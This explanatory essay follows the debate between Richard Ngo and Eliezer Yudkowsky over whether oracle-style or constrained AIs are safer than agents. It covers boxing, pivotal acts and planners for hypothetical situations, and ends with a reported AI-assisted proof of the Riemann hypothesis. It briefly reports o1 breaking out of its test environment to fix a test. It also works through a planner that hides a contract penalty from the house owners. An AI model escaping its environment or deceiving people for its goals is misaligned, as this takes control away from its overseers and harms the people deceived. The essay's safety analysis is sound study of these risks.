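# Richard Ngo on Question-Answering AI ("Oracles") as a Safer Design, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's Replies

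## The 2020 report: safer to deploy, but less useful than an agent

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. It doesn't send emails, move money or run machines, so its answers affect the world only when a person reads them and acts on them. The design appeals to people who worry that a very capable AI might pursue its own goals at human expense. Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky are among those who have argued about it most closely.

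Ngo was a research engineer at DeepMind and later worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), was among the first to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a report of about 15,000 words, presents Ngo's own version of that concern. He and Yudkowsky debated it at length in September 2021. Ngo argued that AIs could become much better than humans at intellectual work while staying far less inclined to pursue goals in the world. Yudkowsky replied that he knew of no restricted system that would be both safe by default and strong enough to prevent a catastrophe.

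The exchange uses the terms "AGI" and "aligned" throughout, and Ngo explained both in an interview with Filan (2022), *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He described AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks, and admitted that this definition is imprecise because nobody yet understands what general intelligence is. By an "aligned" AI he meant, roughly, an obedient one that follows the intention behind an instruction, then comes back and waits for the next. He used "misaligned" to mean power-seeking.

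The idea of an oracle was already old by 2020. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions" and concluded that controlling even this was a considerable challenge. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, distinguished agents from tools. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but has no goal concerning where the driver goes. The first kind of oracle may well have goals, and its keepers rely on the limits they place around it, whereas Karnofsky's tool has no goals to restrain. Ngo's report discusses these ideas in separate chapters, and they need separate treatment.

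### Restricting how the AI thinks

Ngo's report examines what he calls the "second species" argument, that AIs could displace humans as the most powerful species on Earth. The argument has four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; the goals will conflict with human ones; and the AIs will end up in control of humanity's future. Taking each premise as conditional on the ones before it, Ngo was most confident in the first and least confident in the second. He discusses question-answering systems, or oracles, as one way the second premise could be false, and never offers them as a solution to alignment.

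Ngo's explanation of why an agent might be dangerous started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. An AI with a harmless final goal might therefore seek power as a means to it, but only if the goal is large enough for power to help and the AI follows this reasoning even when it leads to extreme outcomes. A calculator gives correct sums without having that as a goal, and Ngo thought much more capable systems might obey instructions in the same way.

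To say which systems count as agents he needed a definition, and none of the existing ones satisfied him. Decision theorists describe an agent as maximising a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes, but practically any behaviour maximises some such function, so the description rules nothing out. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" treats a system as though it had beliefs and desires, which helps only someone who already has a fair idea of what the system desires. Evan Hubinger and colleagues look inside the system for a search guided by an explicitly represented objective, and Ngo wondered what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He proposed six traits instead:

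- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses among those plans by the value of their outcomes. (In moral philosophy the word names a theory of right and wrong. Ngo means only a way of choosing.)
- Scale: effects at great distances and over long periods make a difference to its choices.
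- Coherence: all its parts work towards the one plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts the plan as circumstances change, where a more rigid system would repeat the same pattern.

Each trait is a matter of degree, and a system can have much of one and little of another. Humans fall short on several. They are imperfect consequentialists because they obey rules even when breaking them would benefit them, and they lack coherence when impulse and judgment conflict. Scale is perhaps the hardest of the six traits to picture, and Ngo explained it in the discussion under the chapter using a coffee order. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make it slightly more likely that one arrives. Hardly anyone does, partly to save money, but also because people don't think of the goal as "ensure with maximum probability that I have coffee". Some people approach all their goals without trying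 to maximize the probability of success, and Ngo asked why an AI could not do the same.

He then checked a few familiar systems against the list. His remarks are brief and don't cover most of the cells in the table below. A dagger (†) marks an inference from his definitions, and the other entries are his.

| Trait | Calculator | GPS navigator | Oracle | AGI as traditionally conceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
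| Self-awareness | Probably none | None† | Can be absent† | Present |
| Planning | Probably none | Slight† | Can be absent, or cover only the steps of solving a problem | Present |
| Consequentialism | Probably none | Limited | Can be absent | Present |
| Scale | Probably none | Very slight† | Small† | Present |
| Coherence | Probably none | Slight† | Possibly high† | Present |
| Flexibility | Probably none | Slight† | Some† | Present |

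The navigator is rated "limited" because it reroutes drivers around congestion, which means choosing by outcome. Ngo adds that it perhaps has some of the other traits to a slight degree, but doesn't say which. It seems to plan a little when it compares routes, and to show a little flexibility when it changes the route as traffic builds up.

The oracle column is based on one sentence, in which Ngo says that an agent lacking *either* planning or consequentialism could implement a question-answering system. For example, suppose engineers ask an oracle whether a bridge will hold, and the oracle would be better off, by some standard of its own, with more computing power. To exploit the question, it would have to consider a plan that works by influencing the engineers (its answer alarms them, so they buy a larger computer to check it) and then prefer that plan because of its outcome. An oracle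 that plans only in the form "first work out the load, then the strength of the steel" would never consider that plan. An oracle without consequentialism might understand how the engineers would react to an alarming answer and still give the answer that the evidence best supports.

This protection has gaps. The engineers could come to trust the oracle so completely that they let it decide everything, giving it power it never sought. Ngo lists humans handing over power as a possible route, but puts it largely outside the scope of his report. A reader also objected that a system can be goal-directed even if it considers only a limited range of plans. Ngo conceded that such a limit guarantees nothing, but called it "one contributing factor". He also allows that a highly agentic AI could be safe, since one whose goal was to stay subordinate to humans might never seek influence.

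### Restricting what the AI may do

A developer could also restrict the AI's circumstances without changing how it thinks. Ngo raises this idea in his chapter on control, using the example of a modern human sent back to the Stone Age. He very much doubts that this person could take over the world. Even with modern knowledge, the person could be in only one place at a time, could not travel or send messages quickly, could easily be killed by accident, and would have no infrastructure to use.

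An AGI would escape most of those limits because it is software. Training a deep learning system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever has trained one AGI has enough to run many copies. A misaligned superintelligence with internet access could also buy or hack hardware and copy itself thousands of times. Under constrained deployment, the developers restore the Stone Age limits by keeping the AGI on secure hardware and allowing it only certain pre-approved actions, "such as providing answers to questions". Ngo writes that this "seems significantly safer".

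The system inside such a box could have all six traits at full strength. It would still be an oracle, in the sense that it only outputs answers, but it would also be an agent with reasons to choose those answers for their effects. Yudkowsky had criticised this kind of arrangement well before the debate, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He wrote that keeping events inside their boundaries works much better for boiling kettles than for minds faster and smarter than one's own, and that a powerful optimiser that does not share human values is frightening "even if it only 'wants to answer questions'". This is an argument against relying on the box alone. It leaves Ngo's comparative claim mostly intact, because a hostile superintelligence that can only talk, though very dangerous, is less dangerous than one with access to the internet.

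The two restrictions also fail in different ways, so a cautious developer would want both. The box fails when someone opens it or follows bad advice from the AI inside, and either event is visible, at least in principle. A restriction on thinking fails when training has produced more agency than the developers believe, and there may be no outward sign of this.

### Whether agency comes with intelligence

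The restriction on thinking is worth discussing only if high intelligence can exist without agency, which Ngo thought was possible. He thought that agency is a set of capabilities that training has to develop, and that it "won't arise without selection for it".

He had two main reasons. The first was that the language models of 2020 could already answer a wide range of questions. He could imagine them improving until they answered questions whose answers no human knew, still without any of the six traits. He compared them to the human visual system, which does a lot of useful processing without being very goal-directed itself. The second was Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills humans find hardest are often the easiest for machines, and the reverse. People find scientific research difficult, while wanting things comes naturally to them, so if the paradox holds here too, a machine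 that does research could be easier to build than one with desires. People find this hard to believe because, for their ancestors, understanding the world and changing it went together. Even a system that learns by reinforcement, or from rewards, might not develop every part of agency if its training consisted mainly of answering questions.

In the interview with Filan, Ngo extended the second point. He argued that evolution specialised humans in expanding into new territory, gathering resources and fighting, and hardly at all in mathematics, economics or reasoning about alignment. So AIs might overtake people at the useful and less worrying tasks first, and at seeking power only later. Moravec's paradox may be weaker support for this than it looks, though, because it describes how hard a skill is to engineer from scratch. A language model learns from text that people wrote while pursuing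 their goals, which is full of plans, motives and manoeuvres.

Ngo also gave reasons why AGI might turn out to be agentic anyway. Humans became intelligent by acting in an open-ended environment, and developers might try to get AGI in a similar way, by training an agent with reinforcement learning in a complex simulated world, or perhaps through very long conversations. In such settings an agent that thinks strategically over long periods will generally do better, so training pushes towards agency whether or not anyone wants it. Competition with other agents could add to this pressure, since each would gain by planning further ahead than its rivals, but Ngo found the overall effect hard to predict and noted that interaction between humans had also produced altruism. He did not expect training tasks to be as large or as long as the real tasks that matter, but he expected goals learned on small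 tasks to extend to larger ones, much as some people care about the next millennium even though evolution never selected for that.

By Ngo's own account to Filan, his view is closer to Yudkowsky's than the debate suggests. An obedient AI still has to break a goal into subgoals and pursue them, but its makers want it to make an exception for people and leave them out of its planning. Ngo thinks Yudkowsky is "totally right" that this exception becomes more and more unnatural as the AI's ability grows. But he questions how tightly the abilities are linked in systems that are somewhat, or even noticeably, better than humans. He said that either he did not understand why Yudkowsky's claims about the limit of intelligence should already hold for such systems, or Yudkowsky was trusting an abstraction too much and missing how messy reality can be. This is the range that matters for oracles, since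 a question-answering system doesn't need unlimited intelligence to be useful.

### The pull of the market

Ngo thought several kinds of training could each lead to AGI, some producing more agentic systems than others. He expected economic pressure to push developers towards the most agentic systems, because they would be the most useful. This prediction assumes that alignment problems do not become serious until AGI is close, since users would soon abandon a product that kept acting against them.

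This is because the broader a task is, the less of it people can specify or train an AI for in advance, and the more it helps if the AI can work out for itself how to reach the goal. Ngo applied this reasoning to oracles, suggesting that people might get far less out of an oracle that merely answered accurately than out of an AI that was actively trying to improve their understanding of the world.

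Suppose a student asks why winter is colder when the Earth is further from the Sun. In the northern hemisphere the premise is wrong, because the Earth is closest to the Sun in January. A minimal oracle would correct the premise. A system whose goal is for the student to understand would also identify the misconception behind the question, infer that the student probably hasn't grasped the tilt of the Earth's axis, and choose an explanation based on what the student will believe afterwards. Most people would pay more for the second system. In this example, the change that makes the system more valuable also makes it less safe, because it now chooses its words by their consequences in a human mind, and consequentialism was one of the two traits whose absence made the oracle reassuring.

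Ngo thought most safety researchers would resist that pressure and favour research that leads to less agentic AGIs first, then use those AGIs to help align the more agentic ones that follow. The order matters because the oracle, or something like it, only has to stay safe long enough to be useful. Some researchers had tried to reduce agency directly, for instance through quantilisation, in which a system picks at random from its better options instead of choosing the best one. Ngo thought unclear concepts had held that work back. He wrote that the most realistic point to plan towards was when AIs become much better than humans at safety research.

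Filan argued that good safety research takes strong reasoning about means and ends, as well as knowledge of humans, without which the AI could not tell what counts as safety. He suggested that the two together might already be enough for an AI to start treating people as means. Ngo agreed that this was a reason not to tell a system to solve alignment and then wait for the result. He hoped that better understanding or better supervision would avoid this problem and saw no reason why either had to be infeasible, but said he could not point to a specific proposal that would work now. He was also less inclined than Yudkowsky to think that everything depends on a "pivotal act", a use of the first AGI that stops anyone else from building one that destroys the world.

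Ngo applied the same commercial logic to boxing an AI. He called constrained deployment safer but said it seemed less likely in a competitive marketplace. Judging by the trends of 2020, he found it more plausible that almost everyone would have an AGI personal assistant on their phone.

Six years later, the forecast looks right in direction but too strong so far in its wording. AI assistants are ordinary phone apps, and their makers sell closely related models as agents that browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. But "almost everyone" is still an overstatement, and whether today's assistants amount to AGI depends on a definition that Ngo himself called imprecise. Oracles also did better in one respect than his argument would suggest. Assistants became popular mainly by answering questions, so there was clearly a huge market for answers, though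 not for a product that could do nothing else.

People began turning language models into agents almost at once. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AGI isn't just a technology*, one reader recalled that in the summer of 2020, only a few weeks after OpenAI opened its language model to outside developers, somebody connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous. Google's LaMDA model had access to the live internet soon afterwards. Startups such as Adept then set out to build agents from language models, and OpenAI added plugins and virtual machines that let its models run code and browse. The commenter's explanation, which is close to Ngo's, is that more agency makes the systems more useful, so competition leads developers to keep adding it.

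Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares accept that explanation but consider it incomplete. They write in *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025), on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that laboratories make their AIs agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. But they also hold that AIs become more driven as training makes them more effective, whatever the engineers would prefer. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1, a model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, though nobody had asked it to. Ngo could reply that o1's training had selected for this trait, since the model had learned by reinforcement to solve hard problems, and persistence helps with those. The example fits both accounts, but they have different practical consequences. If agency arises mainly because customers pay for it, a law or an agreement among developers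 could in principle keep some very capable systems as oracles. If it comes with the ability to solve hard problems, a system built only to answer questions could still be an agent, even if its developer offered no agent products.

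## An AI that only proves theorems or does science

Ngo and Yudkowsky held their first conversation on Discord on 5 September 2021, with Soares moderating. They spent most of it on whether the ability to solve hard problems brings agency with it. Ngo began by agreeing that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looked very difficult. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky partly because he expected AIs to be doing most of the work by a certain point, and he thought those AIs could excel at mathematics or science while having few goals in the world.

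### What the AI would be for

Yudkowsky first considered what such an AI would have to achieve. He thought that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years, and they could choose not to scale it up enough to destroy the world. After that, too many groups would have it, and one of them would scale it that far. Someone would therefore have to use an early AGI for a pivotal act that prevents this. He reasoned that the act must require an AI smarter than people, because otherwise people could do it today, and he knew of no such act that they could do.

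Yudkowsky's example was an AGI that builds self-replicating nanomachines and uses them only to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He used it to illustrate roughly how much power is required and how far outside acceptable politics any sufficient act would be, not as a plan. He had a different act in mind, for which an AGI would be easier to align, but did not name it.

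Ngo also proposed using the first AGI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this would be harder to do safely than the nanomachines. An AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than nanoengineering. He said that anyone who could align an AI well enough for that should perform some easier pivotal act first.

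These subjects seemed less dangerous to Ngo because they were closer to "solving intellectual problems" than to "achieving outcomes in the world". He thought a system trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that every output has effects in the world, whatever the programmers call the task. He added that some subjects are dangerous to think about, because a mind that understands them well enough to solve the problem can also easily find strategies that kill people.

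Ngo's distinction holds even though a proof, like a bank transfer, has effects, because a system can produce the proof without having chosen it for those effects. The point about dangerous subjects is harder to answer, since it concerns what the system has to understand, regardless of its goals.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky explained his doubts with the analogy of a developer who trains an AI only on red cars, wanting it to drive them very well and be unable to drive blue ones. The AI will be able to drive blue cars anyway, because colour has almost nothing to do with driving. The developer might get it to refuse, but leaving blue cars out of the training won't make it incapable. In the same way, he thought, proving theorems, chipping stone handaxes and manipulating people all draw on "deep problem-solving patterns", so a system that has learned these patterns for one task is close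 to being able to do the others. He was describing what happens by default with methods like today's, and allowed that people with sufficiently advanced science could build almost any kind of mind.

As evidence, Yudkowsky pointed out that humans can design cars even though, unlike vision, car design has no dedicated part of the brain. He also cited GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. The economist Robin Hanson had once argued to him that AI would need separate training for each of many subjects, and GPT-3 generalised even more than Yudkowsky had predicted in reply.

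Ngo agreed that GPT-3 counted against Hanson, but thought it also counted somewhat against Yudkowsky, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorised an enormous number of shallow patterns. He suspected that it lacked agency for the same reason it lacked general intelligence, and that adding more layers would not be enough to produce an AGI.

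Ngo then used his argument that evolution had shaped humans for gaining power and hardly at all for research. He said it should therefore be much easier to build an AI that equals Einstein at science than one that equals him at taking over the world. He added that human genes pass on very little knowledge, a bottleneck that neural networks don't face. Every child has to learn about the world afresh, so evolution favoured people who could learn new tasks. Yudkowsky accepted the bottleneck as a reason humans generalise so well, and even agreed "in a certain broad sense" with the claim about Einstein. But he thought that people who don't know what science and conquest have in common will always overestimate how far an AI can go in one without the other.

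Ngo replied that ignorance can also mislead people in the opposite direction, because they tend to lump abilities together when they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky agreed and gave the example of someone who didn't know about eyes and ears, who would be too quick to assume that any mind that can see can also hear.

To decide between these two biases, someone would have to say what the shared patterns are. Ngo asked several times, and Yudkowsky answered that he had rarely managed to explain them to anyone and that people might need to work through exercises he had not yet devised. The car analogy doesn't settle the question, because it applies only if mathematics and seizing power differ as little as two colours of paint, which is the point in dispute.

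In his interview with Filan the following year, Ngo questioned the contrast between shallow and deep patterns. He thought AGI would need real reasoning, but he regarded explicit reasoning as a special kind of pattern matching, and noted how much great scientists rely on metaphors and mental pictures. If he is right, AIs should move gradually from shallow to deep thinking and be useful at many stages along the way, but developers would have no clear line at which to stop.

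### From proofs to alignment research

Ngo and Yudkowsky then compared increasingly difficult kinds of intellectual work. The easiest was proving theorems in a form that a computer can check. Ngo imagined training one AI to set problems and another to solve them, and expected the solver to far surpass humans without acquiring any goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky objected that mathematics is full of goals, since people prove small theorems in order to prove large ones. But he thought that a search program wrapped around the network, like the one in the game-playing system AlphaZero, might direct the system toward such goals without the system ever reflecting on itself.

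Yudkowsky described a case in which an AI that only proves theorems might be enough to save the world. In his example, aliens promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. He thought it plausible, though not certain, that people could then succeed with a "shallow mind" that had memorised vast numbers of proof patterns and searched through them very deeply. Ngo wanted to go further, to a mind that understood mathematics more deeply than any human and perhaps understood nothing else. Yudkowsky's concession did not cover such a mind. He said that if some pivotal act required only proofs, it would immediately become the obvious thing to work on, although he did not know how to build even a theorem-proving AI without killing everybody.

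**Science on data that the AI did not collect** requires it to model the real world, because it has to form hypotheses about what caused the data. Humans also have to understand and judge its answers, which can't be checked automatically as proofs can. Ngo thought that modelling the world was a matter of degree. An AI can learn far less about its own situation from particle collider results than from video from a body it controls. Yudkowsky granted that such an AI would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He warned that training might still produce an active scientist by accident, if that was a simple way to solve the problem, and said he knew of no pivotal act that needed only this ability.

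An AI that **designs its own experiments** has to search for one whose results would distinguish between hypotheses. This is planning, and the AI chooses the plan for its consequences. Ngo thought an AI could have a little of this ability, far less than a chief executive needs, and that the training data might determine how much. Yudkowsky cared less about the amount than about the machinery needed for any amount. He said that asking the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not very different from asking for a hundred million. He accepted that there could be something in between, such as an AI that reasons about causes only within a single preprogrammed subject, using a separate part of the system.

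Ngo suggested reaching this middle ground through training. An AI trained only on experiments lasting hours or days would never need a long memory, and after a week or a month it might forget what it was doing. It might lack self-awareness for the same reason. Yudkowsky said that limiting an AI's attention span was already among his tactics for reducing the danger, but that such tactics together would not make an AI safe. Information about past events could leak through the data or the system's internal state. The AI might also handle longer spans than it was trained on. As he remembered it, researchers had trained the model Transformer-XL on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that it could handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase and would have been only a little surprised by a hundredfold one, which suggests that a limit set by training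 alone would need a wide margin.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed most about alignment research, the work Ngo cared about most. Ngo saw it as a particularly hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky thought it resembled other science only in having some science in it, and that it had almost nothing in common with a machine-readable proof. In a summary written three days later, Ngo claimed that AIs will probably be strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at narrow tasks like alignment research, before they are strongly superhuman at seeking power. This is a more modest claim than that an AI alignment researcher would have no agency, and easier to defend, but it leaves open how people would know whether the research was right. A proof checker rejects a bad proof whatever the prover's motives, and nobody has a comparable way to check a method of controlling a superintelligence.

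When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to scientific reasoning later in 2021, Ngo described two pictures of how discovery works. In the first, a scientist pursues goals at every step, choosing hypotheses and ways to test them. In the second, progress depends on flashes of insight, which come from pattern matching that has little to do with the insights' consequences in the world. Oracles look much safer if the second picture is right. Yudkowsky said flatly that the first was true and the second false, because insights come to people whose intuitions have been trained by past success and failure. Ngo agreed that the first probably fits human scientists better, but wondered whether this was only because evolution had optimised them so little for science. He suggested an analogy with sport, where a coach decides what an athlete practises but most of the improvement happens in the athlete's intuitions.

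Ngo moved somewhat towards Yudkowsky's view when they discussed nanotechnology. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, lacked both the concepts needed to design nanomachines and any machinery for inventing them. Ngo found this "fairly persuasive", though he still expected people to find ever cleverer ways of getting work out of narrow systems.

### "A very safe rock"

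At each stage Yudkowsky returned to the question of what anyone would do with an AI weakened in these ways. If a rock could save the world, he remarked, "I can build you a very safe rock." An AI weak enough to be safe by default may be too weak for a pivotal act, and one strong enough may already have the dangerous abilities. In a later conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares asked whether "non-scary cognition" could end the period of acute risk.

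Ngo admitted he had not been very specific. He expected people to use the first such AIs to create great wealth and make many useful scientific advances, in a world that took AGI much more seriously. Yudkowsky doubted this would have time to help. He guessed that less than five years would pass between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could destroy the world if someone turned it up.

Ngo also objected that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default". It assumes that the world ends unless one decisive act prevents it, so it gives no weight to a series of smaller improvements that each make the next one easier. This is a fair criticism. Yudkowsky offered to debate the premise and called it a big crux for him, but Ngo chose to work within the framing for the time being and did not develop the objection.

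On 8 September he named two possible acts:

- AI could help to monitor every potential AGI project, closely enough for the United States and China to work on a joint project without each fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead.
- AI could provide arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that were compelling enough to make the world's leaders slow progress down.

Yudkowsky answered that monitoring strict enough to work was politically impossible, and that any politically possible version would fail once the know-how had spread. He also asked what the AI was contributing, since governments could already try monitoring, though he added that nobody should because it would backfire. Ngo did not say what an AI could do here that human inspectors could not. On the second act, Yudkowsky equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he thought was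 about the worst ability to try to align. This is a strong objection to an AI that persuades presidents, but a weaker one to a demonstration of misalignment that independent scientists can repeat, because they would not have to trust the AI that found it.

In a document of 25 September, Ngo offered what he called "wild speculations" about the politics. He guessed that a good-faith joint AGI project would take about as much competent effort as launching the Apollo programme, and noted that Kennedy had offered the Soviet Union a joint Moon mission. Yudkowsky thought that stopping every other country from becoming a leader in AI, which Ngo had ranked as easier than a joint project, would take an effort closer to the First World War. Carl Shulman, another participant, pointed out that the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain. This changed Yudkowsky's view slightly, but he still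 did not expect cooperation. The best precedent he could think of was the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and he did not consider even that very deep cooperation.

By the end of the document, Ngo had concluded that his measures needed too much competent effort to justify his initial optimism about governance. He gave less ground on how minds work, writing that Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism had convinced him less than he expected. At the end of the later conversation on science, he said that his next step was to find concrete governance plans that excited him, and that this would probably take a long time. His case therefore lacks an account of how a safe but limited AI would prevent someone else from building a dangerous one.

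### The Riemann hypothesis

Ngo wrote in the same document that he expected AIs to become superhuman at theorem-proving and many kinds of science while still far from AGI, and that Yudkowsky seemed to disagree. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the end of the world, meaning that his view allowed for it. He was "not so fine" with an AI designing nanomachinery, which he considered a different order of problem and the only one of the two that led to a pivotal act. Ngo later made the advance prediction that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly".

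Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

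As Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Claude is a large language model. It is therefore more general than the narrow theorem-prover that Ngo and Yudkowsky had imagined. In August an unreleased research version tried the same problem and failed, though Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how it improved a long-standing result on a related one. The mathematician Alpöge steered the search that led to the November proof, according to his account as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news's *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He says that he started with a simpler version of the mathematics, then moved to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

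This supports Ngo's claim about order, since an AI has helped to prove the most famous open theorem in mathematics and has not tried to take over the world. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI could have one of these abilities without the other. Claude was trained on a huge range of human writing, so its other skills need not have come from learning mathematics, and its success can't show what a system trained on mathematics alone would have been like. But Yudkowsky had stressed in 2021 that he was worried more about what people would build first than about what was possible in principle. The result favours him on that point, because the AI that reached this landmark was a general one.

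It is also unclear whether the proof is shallow or deep. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in Romero (2026), *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. That sounds like the work of Yudkowsky's shallow mind, which relies on wide memory and long search. But the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, and Yudkowsky counted inventing new concepts as a sign of depth. Williams reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains such ideas.

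Yudkowsky reacted with alarm. He said the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the announcement to a private company producing "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium". This is compatible with his 2021 comment, since a warning can come before the disaster. Williams also considers the opposite reading, that the intelligence behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

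The proof belongs to the easiest kind of work the two men compared, in which a computer can check the answer. It doesn't show that an AI can choose good experiments or find a reliable way to align a more capable AI. Williams suggests that AI progress may speed up, because solving the problem resembles the mathematical work of making AI models more capable, but adds that nobody knows for sure. Faster progress would leave less time for the gradual improvements Ngo hoped for.

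## An AI that writes plans but does not carry them out

A pivotal act has to change the physical world, so someone or something has to carry it out. When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed their debate on 8 September 2021, Ngo suggested that people could do this. The AI would write a plan better than any human could devise, and humans would decide whether to follow it. Such an AI would be an oracle that answers questions of the form "how could we achieve this?", which would make it much more useful than a theorem-prover.

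### The visual cortex and the cat

Ngo started from the visual cortex, which does impressive work without seeming to pursue a goal. He described the way it recognises a mouse as pattern recognition rather than a search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, but said it was no coincidence that no animal consists entirely of visual cortex. Seeing a mouse helps a cat only because the rest of the cat then finds movements that catch it.

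Ngo tried to work out where in the cat this choosing happens, and Yudkowsky replied that it is spread throughout the cat. When a cat misses a mouse, many parts of its brain change slightly, and those parts later respond in ways that make a catch more likely. None of them has to be comparing plans at the time. Someone who inspected the neurons one by one could therefore miss a goal that the whole animal reliably achieves. Developers could make the same mistake if they looked inside a network for the part that pursues goals and found none.

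Ngo then asked about a system that makes plans much better than any human's but only writes them down. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select the plans. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, he said, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA strings straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email. Ngo returned to the visual cortex, which he suggested can recognise objects without choosing its outputs for their consequences, and asked why a planner couldn't be just as indifferent about which plans it outputs.

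Yudkowsky asked Ngo to predict the answer. Ngo guessed that it would be about training: people can train the planner only by giving feedback on its plans, so it may learn to write plans that get good feedback instead of good plans. Yudkowsky said that such a planner would still be choosing plans by their consequences, in this case whether humans press "approve". But he also made a more general point that applies even if training works perfectly. He argued that a plan is useful because following it leads to one outcome and not to others, so he called a planner with no regard for outcomes "nonwet water". He thought the danger came from the work people wanted done, however the system did it.

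The retyping example is convincing when the person at the keyboard is only copying. A biochemist who understood what the DNA would produce could refuse to send it, which would be a safeguard. So the example shows that putting a human in the middle adds no safety when that human cannot understand the plan.

### Plans for situations that are not real

Ngo next imagined a planner that takes a situation and a goal as its inputs, and supposed that its users describe a situation they are not in. The planner would write a plan that would work there, without trying to achieve anything here. Yudkowsky had earlier described the dangerous kind of problem as a search for inputs that lead to results with a high score. Writing *s* for the situation and *p* for a plan, that description becomes:

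> Plan(*s*) = the *p* that maximises Score(Outcome(*p*, *s*))

Outcome(*p*, *s*) is what would happen if someone followed plan *p* in situation *s*, and Score measures how well that meets the goal.

Suppose a couple want to sell their house within a month. They first try the planner on an invented house with invented owners, who tend to back out if nobody makes an offer in the first fortnight. The best plan includes sensible steps such as repainting the hall and holding all the viewings on one afternoon. It also has the owners sign with an agent whose contract penalises withdrawal, and doesn't mention the penalty, because owners who knew about it might not sign. This harms nobody because the owners are invented. Then the couple enter their own address and habits. This changes only *s*. Score, Outcome and the method of search stay the same, and the planner acquires no desire to sell houses,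 but its plan now traps two real people in the contract.

Yudkowsky granted that a planner for unreal situations was a coherent idea and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous" if anyone could build it. He doubted that training a system on hypothetical problems would reliably make it care only about them. Evolution, after all, selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their explicit aim. He also warned that a plan that would kill or corrupt its operators in the imagined situation might do the same to the actual operators. As an exercise, he suggested giving the safe-seeming planner a real problem without changing anything inside it.

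Soares expected some readers to object that the planner still only describes what would work, while an agent does it. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but said the planner was only "one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous thing. The programmer who connected OpenAI's language model to a command line in 2020 had already taken this step with a much weaker system.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the debate in 2022, made the same point with an imaginary version of GPT-3 that predicts text perfectly. If it were asked to continue a paper that solves the alignment problem, it would write the solution. If it were asked to continue a story about what a malevolent superintelligence did in our present situation, it would describe every move correctly, so it must contain an accurate model of such an agent. That model would lack only a connection to the outside world.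 Alexander thought this less bad than many other scenarios, because the system is not trying to make the connection, but he worried that training might make it by accident if an agent would earn more reward than a well-behaved tool. He ended up convinced that an oracle could turn into an agent this way, but he could not say whether the chance was 50% or 99%.

The formula shows that a planner and an agent can be almost identical in design, but it does not show how often training turns one into the other. It also does not specify what the planner knows. If the planner's model of the house sale covered only paint and prices, its search could never find a step that exploits the owners' anxiety. But a plan for humans to carry out usually has to take account of how humans behave.

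### Two meanings of "consequentialism"

In a summary dated 10 September, Ngo defined consequentialism as problem-solving skills plus "using those skills to choose actions which achieve goals". By this definition, the house planner reasons about consequences but isn't a consequentialist, because it doesn't choose what to write as a means to something it wants. Yudkowsky applied the word to the plan and the task. To explain why, he asked people to imagine the AI from an old thought experiment, which wants only to make paperclips, as a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine's outputs are dangerous even though it has no thoughts.

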